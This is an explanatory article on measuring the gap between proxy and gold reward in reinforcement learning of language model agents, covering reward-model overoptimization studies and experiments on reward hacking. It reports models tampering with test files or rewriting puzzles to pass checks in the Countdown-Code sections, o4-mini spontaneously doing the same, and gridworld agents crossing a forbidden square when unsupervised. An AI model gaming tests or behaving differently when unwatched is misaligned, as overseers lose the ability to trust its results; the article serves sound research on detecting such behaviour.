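# Measuring the gap between proxy and gold reward while language model agents are trained by reinforcement learning

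## What are proxy and gold rewards, and when do they diverge?

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers use it to train language model agents, which run code, search the web or edit files on the way to an answer. The score usually comes from an automatic check that is quick and easy to run, such as a test suite or a second model acting as judge, and it only approximates what the developers want. An agent can therefore learn to score higher without doing the work any better. To check for this, researchers grade the same attempts again with a measure they trust more. The training score is called the proxy reward, and the more trusted score is called the gold reward.

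### How an agent learns from a score

A coding agent might start with a repository that has a bug and a request to fix it. The model writes some text and then a tool call, for instance a command to run a file. Software outside the model executes the command and appends the output to the text the model sees, and the model continues. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with the help of code, describes this cycle as generate, pause, execute and resume, and caps the total length and the number of tool calls. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the tool results. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for choosing the next output based on everything so far. When the rollout ends, a verifier (a program or another model) checks it and assigns the reward.

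*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the training of agents with the earlier, simpler training of chat models. A chat episode has a single step, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. An agent acts over many steps and sees only part of the state of its environment. Its reward may arrive only when it completes the task, for example when unit tests pass, or some of it may arrive earlier for measurable progress.

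Training then adjusts the model's weights to raise the average reward. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, write the objective as J(θ) = E[R(τ)], the expected reward R of a rollout τ when the policy has weights θ. This objective depends only on how probable the policy makes each rollout and what reward that rollout earns, so any aspect of the work's quality that the reward leaves out has no influence on the update. From time to time, the developers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, so that they can later test it as it was at that step.

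*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for the update. For each task, the current policy produces a group of rollouts, and the verifier scores them. GRPO calculates each rollout's "advantage" by subtracting the group's mean reward from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The update makes the outputs in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. A clipping rule limits the size of the change, and a penalty usually discourages drift from a reference model.

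### Why the gold reward stays out of training

The terms "proxy" and "gold" follow *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained chat policies against reward models, networks that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a larger reward model in place of human raters to supply the gold score. "Gold" is a relative term, because this model also only imitated human judgement. They called it gold because they treated it as the ground truth and never trained the policy on it.

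For most tasks, it is too expensive to avoid a faulty proxy by training on the gold reward directly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports training a reasoning model for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 outputs per question. That comes to about 5.3 million outputs in roughly 198 hours, or 27,000 an hour. Experts who spent ten minutes scoring each output would have needed nearly 890,000 hours. They would also have delayed training, because each update has to wait for its scores and one step's 512 outputs would take 85 hours of expert time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that true preferences are noisy and hard to observe even when somebody pays for them.

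Even if expert grading were free and instant, developers would still need a separate measure. Every measure has errors, and training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because of those errors. Once developers train on the expert grades, those grades become the proxy, and developers need another measure to check whether the grades still reflect the quality of the work. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it by recommending that real task metrics be logged separately from the training reward.

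When DeepSeek trained a policy with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. The training reward alone would not have revealed this decline. Codeforces measures programming rather than helpfulness, so the result is better evidence that a neighbouring skill was damaged than that the helpfulness score was false. The team confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage of training.

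### A bad proxy, overoptimization and reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early case of proxy and gold reward diverging. OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route, and assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

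The reward was flawed before training began. DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets changed the optimal policy, so that circling earned the highest score. More or better training would have led to more circling. Presumably nobody noticed the flaw because human players try to win the race rather than circle for points.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward function that correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. This definition excludes the negative of the true reward, which makes behaviour worse when optimized but was never a reasonable substitute. Even for a reasonable proxy, the correlation can break down under optimization.

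*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the breakdown with a small example. A starting policy produces output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes quality with an irrelevant feature and scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On the starting policy's outputs, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88, so a developer who checked a sample would probably be satisfied with the proxy.

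Suppose, in the same example, that training multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ × proxy) and rescales, with λ growing as training goes on. Probability first moves from B to A, and mean quality climbs from 0.74 to about 0.86. Probability then moves from A to C, whose proxy reward is 0.02 higher, and in the limit the policy produces only C. At that point the proxy has reached its maximum of 0.64, and quality has dropped to 0.40. Overoptimization is the stage in which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. The term describes how the two curves move, and the fall in gold reward can come from small drops in quality spread over every rollout, none of which anyone would single out as cheating.

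Reward hacking, by contrast, occurs in individual rollouts that earn proxy reward without doing the task. It can be present while gold reward is still rising, because honest improvement elsewhere outweighs it. GRPO does not distinguish hacks from honest successes. If one rollout in a group of 16 passes the tests on a hard problem, its advantage is about +3.9, compared with +1 for each passing rollout when half the group passes. If that single rollout passed by exploiting a hole in the tests, the update reinforces the exploit as strongly as it would a correct solution.

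An agent can exploit flaws in its environment as well as in the scoring formula. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed reward signals from environments with too few constraints, where a bug or omission lets the agent bypass the challenge even though the scoring logic is sound. Developers fix the first by changing what they reward and the second by changing the environment, though the paper acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy.

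Other papers use these terms more loosely, and some use them more strictly. Wang and colleagues list overoptimization and specification gaming among the synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues use "reward hacking" only when optimizing a reasonable proxy leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy had. In the example of A, B and C, a policy whose quality has fallen from 0.86 to 0.80 is already overoptimized, but by their definition it has not hacked the reward until its quality falls below the initial 0.74.

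Careful design cannot fully rule out divergence between the proxy and gold rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises from 0 to 1 while the true reward falls from 2 to 1. They prove that over all stochastic policies, which choose actions with probabilities, every pair is hackable unless the two functions rank policies identically or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies. The theorem shows only that a harmful change exists, so whether a given training run finds it has to be measured.

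### KL distance

Researchers often plot the two rewards against how far the policy has moved instead of against training steps. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the trained policy π from its starting point π₀, or KL distance. In words, sample rollouts from the trained policy, take for each the logarithm of how many times more probable it is now than it was at the start, and average:

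KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(τ) − log π₀(τ) ], with τ drawn from π.

The KL distance is zero if training has changed nothing, and it grows as the policy more strongly favours outputs that were rare before training. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. In the example above, quality peaks at a KL distance of about 0.6 nats, and the policy that always produces C has a KL distance of log(1/0.02), or about 3.9 nats. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall of gold reward in real chat models.

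When a rollout includes tool calls, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Shen and colleagues note that the environment's factors do not depend on the policy's weights. These factors are therefore the same for both policies and cancel in the formula, leaving a sum over the tokens the model wrote, with the tool results serving only as context.

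KL distance measures the size of a change but not its direction. Gao and colleagues warn that a policy can move a long way without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. They advise against using KL distance to compare different optimization methods. The KL penalty in a training algorithm may also be measured from a different starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so its penalty measured the distance from a recent checkpoint.

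### The gap in pass/fail scores

The gap is mean proxy reward minus mean gold reward on the same rollouts, with both on the same scale. Published definitions differ in sign. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also subtracts true reward from proxy reward, whereas Wang and colleagues subtract proxy from true.

When both scores are pass or fail, the gap has a simple anatomy. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For a single rollout, proxy minus gold is 1 if it passes only the proxy, −1 if it passes only the gold measure, and 0 if the two agree. Averaging over all rollouts gives

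gap = share passing only the proxy − share passing only the gold measure.

The share passing only the proxy is the hack rate. Rollouts that pass only the gold measure are correct work that the verifier wrongly rejected, perhaps because a test insisted on one particular format. Here are 200 invented rollouts at each of two checkpoints:

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pass both | 80 | 70 |
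| Pass only the proxy | 10 | 80 |
| Pass only the gold measure | 10 | 2 |
| Pass neither | 100 | 48 |
| Proxy reward | 45% | 75% |
| Gold reward | 45% | 36% |
| Gap | 0 points | 39 points |
| Hack rate | 5% | 40% |

By the late checkpoint, proxy reward has risen by 30 points and gold reward has fallen by 9, so overoptimization began somewhere between the two checkpoints. Dating the onset would take more checkpoints and a stated rule. At the early checkpoint, the gap is exactly zero because ten rollouts (one in twenty) pass the proxy and fail the gold measure, while ten others fail the proxy and pass the gold measure. The zero gap hides the fact that GRPO is already rewarding the first group.

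The gap can also change when the policy doesn't. If engineers relax the overstrict test at the early checkpoint so that the ten rejected solutions pass, proxy reward rises to 50% and the gap rises to 5 points, even though the rollouts are the same. A hack rate includes both ordinary bugs that a thin test suite misses and code written to get around the tests, and the only way to tell them apart is to read the rollouts.

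For this reason, researchers need both scores for each rollout, not just the two averages. From the averages alone, they can tell only that the hack rate is at least the gap and at most the smaller of the proxy's pass rate and the gold measure's failure rate. The hack rate could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 45% at the early checkpoint and from 39% to 64% at the late one.

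## What does overoptimization look like with chat reward models?

Gao and colleagues could score every answer twice because both their proxy and their gold measure were models. Other researchers had already seen overoptimization with human judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that as the policy was trained to score higher on the reward model, its summaries first improved and then got worse, until the reward model's scores correlated negatively with human preferences. The automatic gold score let Gao and colleagues take enough measurements to fit a formula to the curve, and several later studies copied their design.

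### A large reward model in place of human raters

The experiment used language models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of following instructions. The policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most runs, wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They made 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth for testing. They used the rest to train the proxies, which were reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, while the 6-billion-parameter model supplied the gold score.

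They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The policy's weights stay as they are. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart’s law* recommends this method for studying overoptimization because it works reliably and is easy to analyse. Its KL distance depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a distribution 0.64 nats from the starting policy. The distance is about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. The other method was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO is based on.

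To compare proxies, the team shifted all scores so the starting policy averaged zero and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

### Two formulas for gold reward

With both methods, gold reward rose, peaked and fell while proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fitted the gold curves well once they plotted them against d, the square root of KL distance:

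- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the mean gold reward. α controls its initial rise, and β controls how quickly that rise ends. Both come from fitting the curve for a particular proxy.

For best-of-n sampling, the slope of gold reward is α − 2βd. It reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where gold reward peaks at a height of α²/(4β). (The value α/(2β) is the distance at which the maximum occurs, although one figure caption in the paper gives it as the maximum score.) Gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak.

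For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). The gain peaks there at β × exp(α/β − 1). It returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always e (about 2.72) times the distance of the peak.

With invented values of α = 0.8 and β = 0.4, gold reward under reinforcement learning peaks at d ≈ 2.7, a KL distance of about 7.4 nats, with a gain of about 1.09. The gain falls back to zero at d ≈ 7.4, a KL distance of about 55 nats. The decline is slow at first. By the formula, the policy still has 61% of its best gain at twice the peak's d, whereas best-of-n sampling loses all of its gain at twice its own peak's d.

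The best-of-n formula has been tested more rigorously than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and only then collected data up to n = 60,000, which it predicted well. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after seeing the curves, and it can't hold near the start of training because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward, so in these experiments KL distance predicts gold reward better than it predicts the gap between proxy and gold reward.

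The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and the formula can't always be found from a single one. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a rambling answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

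### Why gold reward falls

Random error in the proxy explains why gold reward rises less than proxy reward, but not why gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting answers for a high proxy score then raises gold reward, on average, by half as much as it raises the proxy score, however strong the selection is.

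Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to the proxy's behaviour on unfamiliar answers. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps, and optimization moves the policy towards these overlong answers. They associate the fitted term α with the loss from noise and β with this failure outside the training data, but they did not test this interpretation separately.

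### Better proxies and KL penalties

The gold reward started to fall later when the proxy was larger. In the reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β decreased smoothly as the proxy grew. The table shows how strongly the peak depends on β, again using invented values, with α fixed at 0.8.

| d | KL distance (nats) | Gold gain if β = 0.4 | Gold gain if β = 0.3 |
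|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.09 (peak) | 1.36 |
| 5.3 | 28 | 0.71 | 1.59 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 14.4 | 207 | −3.84 | 0 |

Cutting β by a quarter moves the peak to almost four times the KL distance. But the two curves are nearly the same early in training, so a developer who looked only at about the first nat of KL could not tell which proxy was better.

More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training on the same data four times made no difference to gold reward, but using four times as many fresh comparisons raised it substantially. The coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size.

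A proxy that scores better on a fixed test may not be better to train on. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal error on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under optimization. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a clear exception in creative writing. Its proxies were language models that compared two stories. Direct judges gave a verdict immediately, while reasoning judges reasoned first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of stories, but policies trained with the direct judges reached a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched settings. One reasoning judge was also a better proxy at an intermediate checkpoint, with 79.2% accuracy, than at a later one with 82.3%. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the worse results, because the two kinds of judge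 also differed in training method and the gold model was itself a direct judge. Larger judges still helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

A KL penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the log-probability ratio between the current and starting policies. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, gold reward depended only on the KL distance between the two policies. The penalty made training settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping early would have done, but it did not raise the gold reward at a given distance. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

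Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reproduced the rise and fall in gold reward with open models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. With a single proxy in those noisy runs, a penalty coefficient of 0.2 prevented the fall but substantially reduced performance. That fits the early-stopping account, since a strong enough penalty keeps the policy from reaching the peak. When they instead trained five proxies from different random seeds and used the lowest of the five scores, a coefficient of 0.01 prevented overoptimization with no notable loss of performance.

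### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a reference model. The log ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's acts as an implicit reward. Removing the separate proxy may not prevent overoptimization.

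*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) reports overoptimization with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. The gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Under loose constraints, the models were often at their best after a quarter of one pass through the data, so repeated examples don't explain the decline. IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO or SLiC.

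Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results support a win rate that rises and then falls smoothly as d increases, but they don't show that the logarithm belongs in the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to preference data that don't fully determine how likely each answer should be. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one comparison that favours A over B and another that favours B over A. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely, assuming they were equally likely in the reference model. The loss is therefore the same whether A and B each have a probability of 50%, or each have 1% and the unseen answer C has 98%, however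 bad C is.

### Whether policy size matters

Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL distance for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites their result to justify its choice of policy. Wang and colleagues also describe overoptimization as remarkably consistent across model sizes.

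This comparison covers only two sizes, and other experiments disagree with it in both directions. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, the smallest model moved furthest from its starting point and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest was more resistant. But with DPO the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy comes with a larger proxy, and the larger proxy may explain the benefit.

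In contrast, Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies reached their best gold score earlier when trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of about 460 recorded steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With direct judges, larger policies simply reached higher gold scores. Raychev and colleagues located the peaks by training step, whereas Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL distance, so the larger policies may just have moved further per step. Even so, a developer who stops every run at the step that suited a small policy could train a large one past its peak.

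### How much optimization the preference data can support

When Gao and colleagues announced their results, they wrote that they suspected there were deeper theoretical reasons behind the formulas. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) offers a partial explanation, which also relates the right KL distance to the amount of preference data.

If the gold rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N draws exceeds the average by about σ√(2 log N). A policy allowed a KL distance of K can do roughly as well as choosing the best of e^K answers, so its gain is at most about σ√(2K). This agrees with the early part of the best-of-n curve, where gold reward grows in proportion to d = √K.

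The preference data impose another cap. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and only some fraction p of those will be relevant to any given prompt. About all other answers the data give no information. Together the two caps give

gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, with well-chosen comparisons and a suitable proxy, a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. The KL budget should therefore grow like log(pM). Slower growth misses available improvement, and faster growth risks overoptimization. Because the growth is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 nats more KL distance.

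The test of how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%. These fits strongly support slow growth, but for that proxy they barely distinguish √log M from log M.

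Their theorem explains why gold reward has a ceiling, but not why it falls. The proxy in their proof is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data, and optimizing such a proxy harder never lowers expected gold reward. Expected gold reward can fall only if the proxy makes worse use of the data, as real reward models do. They also selected and reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written rather than training policies, and they used no human preferences.

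### What the gold score leaves out

The gold score is itself a model's output, so a mistake that the gold and proxy models share raises both curves and leaves the gap unchanged. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't capture any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models might make the synthetic results a poor guide to real ones.

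Raychev and colleagues' results suggest how much a gold model can miss. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but they had no human votes on the stories that the trained policies wrote. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the direct-judge policy's highest-scoring checkpoint began with the same line. When a different model compared the best outputs of policies trained with direct and reasoning judges, it preferred the direct-judge policy's story in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to even to confirm the gold model's ranking. The human-scored summaries of 2020 are better evidence that the rise and fall is real, but they don't validate the formulas.

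The tasks were also narrow. The models wrote single short texts, with no tools to call and no environment to change. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that more capable systems might do so, and that the change could be abrupt enough that the trends they had measured would no longer hold.

### Five features to test on agents

The chat experiments suggest five features of overoptimization that researchers can look for in agents, but these experiments cannot show whether any of the five also occurs on long tasks.

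1. Gold reward rises, peaks and falls while proxy reward keeps rising. A gold curve that only levels off, or one that never turns during the run, would not match.
2. KL distance predicts gold reward by a simple formula. A curve fitted to early checkpoints should predict the gold reward of later ones.
3. A better proxy delays or softens the fall. The comparison needs proxies that differ in size or training data, because accuracy on a fixed test can mislead.
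4. Policy size barely changes the gap at a given KL distance. The chat evidence for this is the weakest of the five.
5. The change is gradual. Average gold reward should drift from one checkpoint to the next, without a sudden drop when the policy discovers a new way to earn proxy reward.

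## How are training environments built so that the true score is known?

In the chat experiments, the gold score came from a second model that could share the proxy's mistakes. To get a more dependable gold score, researchers start with a task that a short program can grade exactly. They add a weaker way of scoring the same work, with a flaw they know in advance, and train the policy only on that weaker score. They also log the exact score for every rollout. This is the gold reward, which papers in this area usually call the true or hidden reward.

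*Better Call Reward* (2026) applies the same training design to legal reasoning. Its proxy rewards surface features of an answer. The true reward is logged but has zero weight in the policy update.

Finding a suitable task is harder than writing such a training loop. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code* that ordinary mathematics training compares the model's answer with the correct one. Proxy and gold reward are then nearly the same, so the policy has little to exploit. Large software tasks offer more to exploit, but grading them properly is expensive and takes judgement.

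### Checking that the scores can come apart

Before training, researchers can check by hand whether a policy could earn the proxy reward without the gold reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) does this for a simulated cleaning robot on a 5 × 5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can vacuum up a patch and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the patch with a rug. The proxy reward imitates a cheap sensor that counts the squares with no visible dirt. The gold reward counts the patches that reach the bin.

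Osei wrote one policy that covers any dirt it stands on and another that always takes dirt to the bin. Each ran for 40 steps on 20 random layouts, with these average results:

| Scripted policy | Final proxy reward | Final gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

The sensor doesn't count the bin's square, so the highest possible proxy reward is 24. An untouched grid already scores 20, and subtracting those 20 points from the proxy reward puts both rewards on the same scale. The gap is then 4.0 patches for the exploiter and 0.3 for the honest policy.

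The two methods earn almost the same proxy reward from the sensor, which matters as much as the difference in gold reward because the outcome of training then depends largely on which method the robot finds first. Covering dirt takes a single action, while delivering it takes a chain of actions that random exploration rarely completes.

Osei then trained a small neural network on the proxy for 500 episodes. The network also received a small bonus for moving towards dirt or the bin, calculated so that it doesn't change which policy is best. Gold reward stayed near zero, and the final policy scored 23 on the proxy and 0 on the gold measure. This is reward hacking without overoptimization, in which gold reward first rises and then falls. The network was not a language model, and it trained on only one layout.

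Osei also proves that the gap in this grid always equals the number of patches that the robot covered or picked up without delivering. However, the reported check on the trained policy is inconsistent, because it gives a proxy gain of 2, but a final score of 23 on a grid that starts at 20 implies a gain of 3.

### Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues applied the method to language models. Their task is a number puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. For example, it can reach 22 from 3, 5 and 7 with 3 × 5 + 7. The model receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it returns edited versions of both in a single response.

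The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The gold reward is 1 if the model's expression solves the original puzzle. Because the model can change both files, it can pass by weakening the test or changing the puzzle. Comparing the two scores gives the hack rate without human judgement.

The team used GRPO to train eight open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The training reward combined the proxy with a basic reward for correct formatting. Only two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles, although they had the same loophole available, since GRPO can reinforce a hack only after the policy has produced one.

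### How a few bad examples changed the outcome

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. To imitate this, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, a stronger OpenAI reasoning model than the one being trained, and kept the 15,599 that passed the proxy test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, were hacks. Without being asked to, o4-mini had sometimes tampered with the files when it couldn't find a solution, and the proxy test could not detect this.

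The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero. The hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had not hacked when trained directly, then peaked at 80% to 90% during training and were more than 96% in the final evaluation. But Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero, and Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

A control run with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct links the change to the hacking examples. When the team removed those examples before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning, the hack rate stayed near zero and gold reward reached about 78%. With the examples left in, the final hack rate was 96.3%, so at most 3.7% of those rollouts can have solved the puzzle.

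The 96.3% figure comes from always taking the model's most likely next token. With more random sampling, the same model hacked in 85.0% of rollouts. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained without the examples, the two rates were 60.7% and 60.0%. Hack rates at two checkpoints are therefore comparable only if the sampling settings match.

The examples may also have taught a particular method of hacking. In nearly all its hacks, the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model tampered with the test, as o4-mini had done. The 3-billion-parameter model always changed the puzzle into one it could solve. The two models also differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

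### Whether the proportion or the number of hacks matters

The team varied the contamination by building fine-tuning sets of 2,000 solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. They trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on each set and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The sets with more hacks led to earlier hacking. Llama 3.2 3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three sets. After the 5% set, Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B at about 40%. Both reached 45% to 52% after the 10% and 20% sets.

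Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the proportion of hacks is what matters. But in a set of fixed size, doubling the proportion also doubles the number, here from 100 to 200 to 400. The test rules out dataset size as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the proportion from the effect of the number.

A comparison with the earlier runs suggests that the proportion of hacks in the training data matters more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B stayed below 20% after training on about 190 hacks among 15,599 solutions, but reached about 80% after training on 100 hacks among 2,000.

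Without any fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-3B reached a hack rate of about 60%, three times its rate after fine-tuning on the contaminated 5% set. The mostly honest solutions in that set seem to have reduced hacking, presumably because the model could already solve more puzzles when reinforcement learning began.

### What happened to gold reward

In the two models that learned to hack without fine-tuning, gold reward levelled off at about the time hacking began. In the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, gold reward fell while proxy reward rose. Only the pattern in the fine-tuned models is overoptimization, and it matches the first of the five features from the chat experiments.

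The fall means these models stopped using a method that had worked. Khalifa and colleagues describe hacking as competing with honest reasoning and displacing it. One likely reason is that tampering works on every puzzle, while honest attempts fail on the hard ones. GRPO shifts a model toward a method that always succeeds and away from one that succeeds only sometimes.

### Gridworlds for language agents

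A Countdown-Code rollout is a single response, whereas *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses environments where the model has to act repeatedly. These are adapted from the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small grid games published in 2017 for other kinds of learning agents. For up to 50 moves, the language model sees the grid as text, reasons about it and chooses a direction. The prompt doesn't explain the goal.

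They trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, using GRPO on four of the games. In two of these, the observed reward used for training differs from a hidden reward that reflects what the designers wanted:

- In Absent Supervisor, a short route crosses a forbidden square. The observed reward penalizes the agent for crossing only when a supervisor is present. The hidden reward requires the same behaviour whether or not anyone is watching.
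- In Boat Race, the observed reward pays the agent for entering arrow squares in the right direction, while the hidden reward measures progress around the track. The agent can collect observed reward by moving back and forth.

Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures. The table gives the results for the two larger ones. The scores after training are approximate.

| Game and model | Observed, before → after | Hidden, before → after | Gap, before → after |
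|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B | −50 → 25 | −56 → 10 | 6 → 15 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −63 → 40 | −63 → 25 | 0 → 15 |
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 → 22 | −23 → 0 | −1 → 22 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 → 22 | −29 → 0 | −7 → 22 |

The 7B scores for Absent Supervisor after training come from two of the three runs, because the third stalled. The smaller models followed a similar pattern, and their hidden reward in Absent Supervisor stayed near zero, far below observed reward.

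The gap widened in all four rows, as Çağatan and Zhao report. Their figures also show hidden reward rising by 23 to 88 points, although they write that training fails to improve hidden performance and can degrade it. The models played badly on every measure at first and learned to collect both kinds of reward, but observed reward rose faster. The before-and-after figures therefore show a growing gap but not overoptimization.

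Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap in Absent Supervisor narrows for the largest model, which has 14 billion parameters, but their approximate scores put the gap at 15 points for both sizes. The larger model's hidden reward was clearly higher. Its runs on these two games ended before training converged because they were too expensive to continue.

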